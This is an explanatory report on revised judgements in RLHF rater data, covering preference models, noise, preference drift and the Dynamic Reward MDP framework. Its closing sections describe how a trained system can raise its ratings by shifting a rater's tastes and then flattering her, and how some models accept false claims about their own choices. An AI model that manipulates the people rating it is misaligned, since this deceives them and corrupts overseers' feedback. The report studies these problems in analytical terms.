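# When Raters Change Their Minds: Revised Judgements in Human Feedback for AI

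## What raters do, and what counts as changing their minds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score the outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF where no program can check the output, for example to judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal was warranted. Papers call the people who judge outputs annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, and this report calls them all raters.

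A rater who sees the same output again may judge it differently, and this change is called a revision. Researchers have explained revisions as random error around a steady opinion, as a change in what the rater wants, and as reasoning from something the rater has since learned or noticed. A developer with both judgements must train on one or average them, and the right choice depends on which explanation is correct.

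### The task from the rater's side

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors produced its data. A contractor saw a user's request, such as to summarise a news article, with one output at a time. They gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs for that prompt, between four and nine of them, from best to worst, with ties allowed. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, contractors had written guidance to ask themselves which output they would rather get from an assistant trying to help them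 with the task.

Anthropic's set-up was looser. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. The researchers largely left raters to decide what "helpful" meant. The interface also recorded how strongly a rater preferred one reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, whether the preference was moderate or overwhelming.

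Other interfaces collect more or less detail. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale that forces the rater to prefer one output, and a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He reports that nearly everyone trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected output, whichever interface they use.

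### From comparisons to a reward

A pile of choices cannot by itself tell a training algorithm how good a new output is. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. It assigns each output a number, its reward $r$, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

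$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Suppose raters choose A over B in 7 of 10 comparisons. Those answers are most likely when $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards equals 0.7, so the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The answers determine only the difference, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit them as well as rewards of 100.85 and 100.

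In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this model to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Their raters watched two clips of a second or two each and said which they preferred. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. With this allowance, 7 choices out of 10 imply a larger reward difference, about 0.96, since some of the three dissenting answers now count as mistakes. The size of the reward difference therefore depends partly on an assumption about why raters contradict one another.

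In practice nobody solves for each pair separately. The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues turned each ranking into all the pairs it contains, 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. For every pair the training loss was

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The loss shrinks as the network scores the preferred output further above its rival. About 33,000 prompts went into this stage. The language model then practised on fresh prompts, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards outputs with high reward, and a penalty kept it from straying too far from the model it had started as.

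Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give the derivation in brief. If a language model $\pi$ were already the best possible one under the reward and the penalty, its reward for an output $a$ would equal

$$r(x,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

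Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two outputs to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. This leaves a Bradley–Terry loss in the language model's own probabilities, so the comparisons can train the language model directly. DPO removes a stage from the pipeline but keeps the assumption about raters, so a revision raises the same difficulty for both methods.

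### One answer per comparison

Pairs rarely get as many as ten answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, because of cost. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to a single answer would push the reward difference towards infinity. The network gives moderate scores partly because the same parameters also have to fit many thousands of other comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that collecting one answer per pair looks safe because of an assumption that answers from different raters, wordings and settings are interchangeable. He adds that standard pipelines have no step for correcting a label afterwards.

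Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as two clips and a choice, without identifying the rater or the day. If a rater picks A in March and then picks B when shown the same pair in June, a dataset in this form would contain two contradictory rows that look just like a disagreement between two people. With one win each, the Bradley–Terry fit for that pair is a reward difference of zero. That estimate is reasonable if the rater is indifferent, but not if the rater found out in May that A contained a serious error.

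Some datasets collect several answers per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses two of them: MultiPref, with four annotations for each pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also calls for three to five independent raters, who each justify their answer in a sentence or two, and then keeps the three answers that agree most closely. The extra answers help with studying disagreement between people, but they cannot reveal a revision because they come from different raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that in the more widely used datasets the same respondent rarely rates the same output twice. They chose the PRISM dataset partly because it happens to contain such repeats.

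Some studies ask raters to judge the same items again to see whether they change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the identical pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. The researchers counted a judgement as stable if the participant favoured the same response both times, so moving from "much better" to "slightly better" did not count as a change. Ghafouri and colleagues used scores out of 100 and set the threshold for a change at 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts they saw within a rater. The number of revisions a study finds depends a good deal on how it defines a change.

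A rater can also change an answer without changing their mind. The instructions for InstructGPT evolved during the project. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who favoured a useful but slightly false answer under the earlier rule and marked it down under the later one would have followed instructions both times, because the question had changed. Similarly, a rater may give different scores to two requests that are worded differently but mean nearly the same thing. The gap may well be a sign of unsteady judgement, but it isn't a revision in the strict sense, which requires judging the same item twice.

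### Four occasions for revision

Raters revise in different circumstances, and it helps to sort these by what happened to the rater between the two judgements.

Raters sometimes score the same item differently **without having learned anything relevant** in between. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave one exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the model offers help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater probably didn't discover anything new about such a simple exchange, so attention, mood or a different use of the scale are likelier causes.

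**More outputs.** The item stays the same, but the rater has since seen many others and may have a new sense of what is normal or possible. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* ranked models by how often raters preferred each one, and found smaller gaps between them than in an earlier experiment. The main difference between the two experiments was a change in how the models generated text, but the paper notes that raters' expectations may also have shifted, since they had mostly been working with better models. No one rated an old item again, so the experiments don't show whether raters would have revised their earlier judgements.

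**Arguments.** Someone gives the rater a reason to judge differently. This is routine in some labelling projects. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes "harmonization", a family of procedures for reaching a single label, which can include a thorough discussion of each item raters disagree on. A rater who switches sides in such a discussion may have heard a good point or may have given way to a more stubborn colleague, and the final label doesn't show which.

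**Consequences.** The rater learns what the output led to, or would have led to. Raters usually judge an output before this is known. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking InstructGPT's contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the question took too much guesswork about how the output would be used. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work, and the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. A rater who later clicks such a link, or follows the advice and sees it fail, has a reason to revise the rating that they did not have when they gave it.

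The occasions for changing a judgement can overlap. Raters may bring up the dead link in a discussion, and a rater who reads fifty more summaries may realise from the last one that the first left out the main point.

### Three explanations in one notation

An experimenter can arrange and record an occasion, but has to infer why the answer changed. The three explanations are easiest to compare as three versions of the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $P_t(A \succ B)$ be the chance that a given rater prefers A to B at time $t$.

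Noise:
$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Preference drift:
$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_t(A) - r_t(B)\big)$$

Reasoning:
$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[r(A) \mid I_t] - \mathbb{E}[r(B) \mid I_t]\big)$$

Under noise, the right-hand side contains no $t$, because the reward is fixed and the answer varies randomly around it. Revisions still occur often. A rater who favours A with probability 0.7 and answers independently each time will give two different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of repeats, without any change of opinion. For a strong preference, with a reward difference of 3, the figure falls to about 9%. Under noise, revisions should therefore cluster on close calls and go in both directions.

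Under preference drift, the reward itself is indexed by time. A rater might like chatty answers in March and be tired of them by June. Both judgements were accurate when the rater gave them, but the earlier one is now out of date. Son and colleagues use this form, which they call the Dynamic Bradley–Terry model, and point out that real changes in preference look like label noise when a method assumes a fixed reward.

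Under reasoning, the rater's information $I_t$ changes over time, while what the rater cares about stays fixed. The rater chooses based on the reward they *expect*, given what they know. Suppose reply A relies on a web link and is worth 2 to the rater if the link works and −1 if it does not, while reply B is worth 0.5 either way. A rater who thinks the link is 80% likely to work expects 1.4 from A, which is 0.9 more than B, and chooses A with probability 0.71. If the rater then clicks the link and finds it dead, the expected reward of A drops to −1 and the probability of choosing it to 0.18, although the rater's values have not changed. For the formula to cover arguments as well as facts, $I_t$ has to include considerations the rater had overlooked, since a good argument often tells people only what they could have worked out from the page in front of them.

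The border between drift and reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined. Son and colleagues list new information among the causes of preference drift, and if $r_t(A)$ means "how much the rater favours A at time $t$, all things considered", the dead link is a case of drift like any other. The notation above reserves $r$ for what the rater values and puts beliefs into $I_t$. This separation is useful when the two accounts predict different things. If the rater's values have changed, the first judgement was right for its time, and telling the rater in March what they would know in June would not have changed it. If the rater has learned something, having that information in March would have changed the first judgement.

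A single revision can mix all three. Suppose the rater who chose A in March chooses B in June. By then the link has turned out to be dead, three months of terse replies have changed the rater's taste in prose, and it is late on a Friday. The full expression would carry both indices,

$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t(A) \mid I_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_t(B) \mid I_t]\big)$$

and two answers, one A and one B, are far too little to separate its parts. Separating them takes repeated judgements in which an experimenter holds something still: the same item with nothing new to learn, or the same rater before and after a single fact.

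## The view that revisions are noise

If revisions are random error, a developer does not have to explain them. A rater who chose A in March and B in June made a mistake on one of the two days, and with enough other answers the developer does not need to know which. Kraus and Kroll define this kind of noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and attribute it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and simple mistakes. The usual remedy is to collect several answers and keep the most common one. This works as long as raters are right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent.

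### What averaging can do

Suppose A is the better of two outputs, and a rater picks the wrong one with chance $e$ on each pass. The two passes agree when both are right or both are wrong, so test–retest agreement is

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Measuring the error rate $e$ directly requires knowing the right answers, but researchers can infer it from how often a rater gives the same answer when shown an item again. Agreement of 68% means $e(1-e) = 0.16$, which gives $e = 0.2$. A rater who contradicts themselves on about a third of repeats is therefore still right four times in five.

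If three such raters vote, the majority is wrong when all three err or exactly two do:

$$e^3 + 3e^2(1-e) = 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104$$

Taking the majority of three votes lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. With five votes it is 5.8%, and with nine about 2%. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the three votes come from three people or from one person on three days.

By the same formula, two different raters who agree 75% of the time are each wrong only about 15% of the time if their errors are independent, and at 60% agreement about 28%. Agreement rates are commonly misread as implying more error than this. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, cites rates of 60–75% and concludes that at least a quarter of the labels are noise. Quan also found that raters agreed more often on which text was better when they first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic. The extra step may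 have made them more careful. It may also have led them to weigh the same qualities, in which case some of the earlier disagreement was not error.

Averaging helps even when each pair has a single label, because a reward model is fitted to all the pairs together. If random mistakes flip a share $e$ of the labels, a true choice probability $p$ becomes $e + (1-2e)p$. With $e = 0.2$, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.74, and a probability of 0.5 is unchanged. The mistakes shrink reward differences, but they don't reverse the order of two outputs while $e$ is below one half.

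Measuring $e$ is inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5–8% of their items twice, and calculate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to judge an individual's consistency. That looks optimistic, because a rater whose true agreement is 68% could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88% on 20 repeats. The method is much better at estimating the error rate of a group of raters than at identifying a bad one.

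### Answers with no opinion behind them

The error rate $e$ presupposes that the rater has an opinion and sometimes misreports it. A harsher version of the noise view is that some answers express no opinion.

The classic source for this view is a study of American voters, Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the same people answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers were least stable on the question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and utilities. Converse thought that the typical respondent had probably never considered the issue before and would never do so again, except in an interview, and an answer given in that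 state is called a non-attitude.

He also proposed a simple model in which some people have fixed opinions and the rest guess afresh each time. Under this model, 65% agreement implies that 70% of respondents are guessing, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If everyone instead has an opinion but sometimes misreports it, the formula with $e$ gives the same 65% agreement when people misreport about 23% of the time.

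Repeating the question does little to distinguish these two accounts. Converse reasoned that people who switched sides between the first two interviews must be guessers, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. Occasional slips would also make those answers unrelated, because someone who switched slipped in exactly one of the first two interviews and is equally likely to have slipped in either. With four interviews, the guessing model predicts that 39% of people take the same side every time, and the slipping model predicts 36%.

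The same respondents were far steadier about which party they identified with than about any policy, and steadier about school desegregation than about foreign aid. A single error rate for all questions would not produce that pattern. Converse also estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would hold their positions over two years, although he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeated interviews.

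Averaging more votes reveals an opinion that raters sometimes misreport by mistake, but if raters are guessing, the votes stay evenly split however many a developer collects. Pure guesses do little harm to a reward model. The model learns from them that two outputs are equally good, which is reasonable if nobody has a view. Raters without a view do more harm when they fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer reply, because the model will learn the habit.

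### Preferences built while answering

People may also care about the options without having ranked them in advance. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often work out a preference while answering, and that how the question is asked affects the preference they reach.

The main evidence comes from gambling. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each. They repeated the exercise on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with pairs such as this one:

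- a safer bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 88% of the gamblers put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions at similar rates, but these figures imply that only about 11% of those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet.

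Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas people who choose focus more on the odds. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the result, but the reversals persisted after they controlled for thirteen possible flaws. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

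Constructed preferences are a problem for the noise view because they can be perfectly repeatable. If a rater always picks A in a direct comparison but always gives B the higher score, the rater never revises a judgement, yet the developer gets opposite labels from the two interfaces. High test–retest agreement is good evidence against guessing, but it does not show that the rater held the preference before being asked. Adding more raters would not help either, since they would build their preferences from the same question.

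### Both ideas applied to rating data

Ghafouri and colleagues brought this research to AI feedback in a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people converse with language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 raters score how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. Using a 15-point threshold, they counted 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) as inconsistent.

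Those rates depend heavily on which pairs qualify. In an appendix, the researchers searched PRISM more widely at the same similarity threshold and found 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Even among the original 136 pairs, only 65 had practically identical prompts and replies. In the rest, raters may have given different scores because the replies differed.

In 44 cases the prompt, reply and model were the same, so these are revisions in the strict sense. The researchers sorted them into four categories based on the content, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

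| Category | Cases | Example, with the rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (rater confused or not reading) | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a user's view on insurrection: 63 and 85 |

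The Kanye West case shows why the researchers separate the first two categories. A rater could fairly call that answer balanced one day and evasive the next, so each score carries some information about what the rater values. The researchers accept that training on such answers can be sensible, because someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

The table's figure of 57% for non-attitudes covers only the 44 cases the researchers selected because the scores differed by 15 points or more. They do not report how many identical exchanges received similar scores both times, so, as they acknowledge, the sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The categories also rest on judgement. The researchers counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, largely because they had decided that nobody could have a real preference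 about a greeting. The rater whose scores for "Hello" ranged so widely might have had no opinion, or might have been unsure what the scale was for.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of reworded requests. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing, and in 16.7% of these comparisons a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a nearly equivalent request about manipulating boron levels. The average score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings. Independent errors would mostly cancel out in an average over about 90 raters, so the wording seems to have pushed many of them in the same direction.

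### Do the steady raters only look steady?

The paper's most consequential claim is that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. Raters who were less consistent than the median scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

A more mundane explanation is that strict raters score so close to the top of the scale that their scores have little room to vary. Suppose a rater's impression of an item varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an item in the middle of the scale, two scores will differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time. If the rater's average impression is exactly 100, the scale cuts off every upward swing, and such differences occur only about 9% of the time, even though the rater is equally unsteady. People who score everything near the ceiling would therefore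 look consistent on the 15-point test even if their impressions varied as much as anyone else's. The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6 points each, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other. For two questions about security research, which averaged just under 50, the figure was 63%.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, however, for the claim about permissiveness. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same rater's scores. This removes the simplest ceiling effect, because a rater who scores everything between 90 and 100 has little variation either within a theme or in a random selection.

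A narrower ceiling effect remains. A rater who gives 100 to all ten prompts about self-harm and 0 to ten harmless ones has an average score of 50 and a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. A second rater who gives 100 to the five worst self-harm prompts and 0 to everything else has an average of 25 and a ratio above 1, so they count as permissive and inconsistent. Yet each might repeat all twenty of their scores if asked again. The measure compares ratings of different prompts, so it cannot distinguish an unsteady rater from one who draws finer distinctions within a theme.

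Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, first drawing from all raters and then only from the more consistent half. They report as their headline result that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix they count 17 changed prompts, and they do not reconcile the two figures. They also do not compare the result with removing half the raters at random, which would change some close votes too. If the consistency measure partly tracks strictness, the labels may have changed largely because the filter removed lenient raters. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

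### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness, people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for another, is further evidence for this view. In the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Later studies swapped answers to moral and political questions, and participants noticed a third to a half of the changes to their moral views.

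Wu ran a version of this experiment with AI outputs. He had 50 people on the crowdwork platform Prolific each compare 20 pairs of replies. After some comparisons, a new page showed one reply on its own, told the rater that they had selected it, and asked why it was better. For each rater, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected. Raters objected in 18 of these 200 trials, or 9%.

The raters' explanations are more revealing than the detection rate. In 21% of the swapped trials, raters praised something found only in the reply they had rejected. In 34.5%, they described the reply they had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to trace to either reply. So more than a third of the time, the original judgement still influenced a rater who raised no objection. Some raters may also have noticed the swap and said nothing,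 because nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards.

Wu found that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why they chose as they did, which is a problem for any project that uses written reasons to check labels. The experiment does not show that 91% of preferences are unstable, because Wu swapped the choice on the explanation page and did not ask anyone to judge the pair again. A rater who missed the switch might still have picked the same reply if shown both again. The swap also came after the rater had chosen, so in an ordinary pipeline the original label would stand.

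Replacing people with language models would not guarantee independent errors either, because a person who states an opinion can push many model judges in the same direction. Wu had 15 models compare 200 pairs of replies, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the others in 4% to 33%. When he instead described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better, the median model yielded 91% of the time. In a further test, where models at first gave only their choice without reasons, four accepted the false attribution much more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 52%, but six still corrected it almost every time.

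### Errors that lean one way

Averaging fails when raters tend to make the same error. Suppose an output contains a flaw that misleads 60% of raters. A majority vote of three raters will then be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine will be wrong 73% of the time. Adding raters also makes the wrong label look more certain. Anthropic's raters probably made this kind of error when they favoured replies with dead links.

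Wu's experiments on corrupted labels show how much the pattern of errors matters. He trained reward models on about 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of them. Swapping 10% of the labels at random reduced accuracy on unseen pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. The average reward difference shrank much faster, halving at about 16% corruption in a small model and about 33% in a larger one. This roughly matches the theory of independent mistakes, which predicts that such errors mostly preserve the order of two outputs but lower the model's confidence in it.

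He then swapped the same share of labels, 30%, but only on the closest calls. The smaller model now disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, up from 20% with random swaps. Carelessness alone could not have this large an effect, because even raters who guessed would get only about half of the close calls wrong, and Wu reversed them all. The experiment shows how a consistent bias on close calls would affect the model, but not whether raters have such a bias.

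Defenders of the noise view can reply that a better model of the errors would absorb such leanings. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard position and agree that the tools exist. One way to write such a model is to extend the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater $i$:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k_i\,[r(A) - r(B)] + b_i\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big)$$

Here $k_i$ measures how closely the rater's choices follow the reward, $f$ is a feature such as whether a reply contains a link, and $b_i$ is the rater's pull towards that feature. A pure guesser has $k_i = 0$ and $b_i = 0$, so the model can represent non-attitudes and learn to ignore them. It can also correct for a rater who likes links more than others do. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise model blurs differences a developer needs to act on, since the developer should discard an answer that reflects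 a non-attitude but rewrite a question that confuses raters. A model with terms for both would partly meet that objection.

It would not deal with a leaning that all raters share. If we add $c f$ to every reward and subtract $c\,k_i$ from every $b_i$, the formula predicts exactly the same choices for any number $c$. The data therefore cannot show whether raters value links or mistakenly trust them, however many comparisons a developer collects. Finding out requires information from outside the ratings. For instance, someone could click the links, or tell raters that the links are dead and see whether they choose differently.

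## The view that revisions are changes in what raters want

An old rating can accurately record a preference the rater no longer holds. Someone learning to program may prefer a reply that explains every line of code, then a year later find the explanations tedious and prefer the code alone.

If what raters want changes, keeping their old answers can do harm, whereas on the noise view old answers are as good as new ones. Suppose a rater preferred long explanations as a beginner and now prefers shorter ones. She rated a hundred pairs of explanations as a beginner and has rated twenty since. A reward model fitted to all 120 ratings will favour long explanations, and the more pairs she rated as a beginner, the more strongly it will favour them.

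Plenty of research outside AI shows that wants change, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects much of it. Adolescents care more than adults about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people increasingly favour close relationships. Hunger and scarcity push people towards choices that bring quick relief. People plan to wait for the larger, later of two rewards, then take the smaller one when it is close. Choosing can also change what people want. They come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, most often when they had no firm preference to begin with. Raters make choices all day, so some of the changes in their answers may come from the work itself.

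Much of this research concerns changes that take years or pass within hours. The slow changes matter to developers who reuse a dataset for a long time. Those that pass within hours are hard to tell from noise, and few developers would want to train a system on a rater's temporary mood.

If revisions are noise, the average answer should stay the same whether a day or a year has passed. If they reflect a lasting change in what raters want, they should tend in one direction, and answers should agree less with the first rating as the gap grows. But shared new information could also push everyone the same way, so a trend is evidence against noise but doesn't prove that anyone's tastes have changed.

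### One person, a population or a different panel

Developers often see only pooled answers. Suppose the share of raters choosing the chattier of two replies rises from 50% in spring to 65% in autumn. Individual raters may have come to like chatty replies more. The population may have changed without anyone changing their mind, as happens when a new generation replaces an older one. Or the developer may have hired different people.

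A formula in a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, helps to keep these apart:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g(x)\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the share of all raters who give answer $y$ to question $x$, $g$ is a group of raters, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the total. Suppose one group picks the chattier reply 80% of the time and another picks it 20% of the time. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure is 50%. If the first group grows to three quarters of the panel, the figure rises to 65% even though no one has revised a judgement. If the groups instead stayed equal in size but swapped tastes, the figure would remain 50% even though everyone had changed.

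A developer can correct for a changed panel by reweighting the old answers, but needs fresh ratings if the population has changed. The developer can find out whether individuals have revised their judgements only by asking the same people again.

### A decision process with a changing judge

Even with a perfect record of how one person's wants change, a developer would still have to choose which wants to serve. The system's own behaviour may also influence those changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally modelled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

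They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a system that acts over time. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function $R$ assigns a reward to what happened. The system's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, replaces the single function with a family of functions $R_\theta$ and lets $\theta$ change along with the world:

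$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next step. The parameter $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, meaning anything in her that affects how she evaluates an event. The same event can therefore have one value for her earlier self and another for her later self. Each $R_\theta$ also assigns values to events that happen when she is in a different state of mind, so she can have a view now about how a system should treat her later.

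The paper's main example is Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer who always wants to see more. No policy is best by both his original and his later preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world would not help, because someone must still decide whether to judge the first showing by his original preferences or his later ones.

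Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards cannot separate the three. However, they think that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change of reward.

### Ten rounds with one rater

A system that can change what a rater wants can raise its ratings by giving answers she would originally have scored lower. For example, a rater might score one answer in each of ten rounds. If the system leaves her taste alone, she gives each plain answer 1 point, for a total of 10. The system can instead spend one round changing her taste, for no points, and then give her flattering answers that she scores at 2 points each in the other nine, for a total of 18. By her original standard, each flattering answer is worth 0.2 points, so the same ten rounds total 1.8.

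A system trained on the total of a rater's ratings, as she gives them, can raise that total by making her easier to please as well as by giving better answers. It can do this without a plan or a theory of the rater, because training varies the system's behaviour and strengthens whatever tends to come before higher totals. When the rater happens to acquire a taste for flattery during a run, that run ends with a higher total, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to it.

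The incentive depends on the horizon, the number of rounds that training counts. Over $H$ rounds, the change earns $2(H-1)$ points and no change earns $H$, so the change earns less over one round, the same over two and more from three onwards. If the rater objects to the change and gives it −9 points, it earns less over ten rounds (9 points against 10) but still earns more over twenty (29 against 20). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change once and cannot change back. If the best average score per round is higher after the change than without it, the change earns more in total over a long enough horizon, however many points it loses at first.

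Shorter horizons remove this incentive but can create others. A recommender system that counts only the next click does best by showing clickbait. Clickbait erodes users' trust and lowers later scores, which a longer horizon would count.

The ten-round example also depends on training that rewards early behaviour for later ratings. InstructGPT wasn't trained that way, because a fixed reward model scored each reply by itself. Recommender systems trained on long-run engagement come much closer, as would an assistant trained on users' ratings across long conversations. But even a single reply can influence the person reading it by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. Raters judge a reply only after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to scoring by the person's final state of mind.

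Usage records would not reveal the problem, because the changed rater keeps coming back for flattery and rates it highly, just as a satisfied user would. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the general point that people's repeated choices may reflect what a system showed them earlier, an existing preference, or both.

### Eight candidate standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might give a system in a DR-MDP, each specifying which version of the person scores each round. They find a failure in every objective.

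| Objective | Who scores each round | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is in that round | Often pays the system to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so any influence that wins her over is acceptable |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock her into old wants, or make her miserable in pursuit of them |
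| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is in that round, but the system may not alter how she would have changed anyway | Rules out good influence too, and may leave little the system can do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, counting this round only | Can still favour influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
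| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still turn her into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become: none may find the system worse than inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one version without being worse for another | Often allows only inaction |

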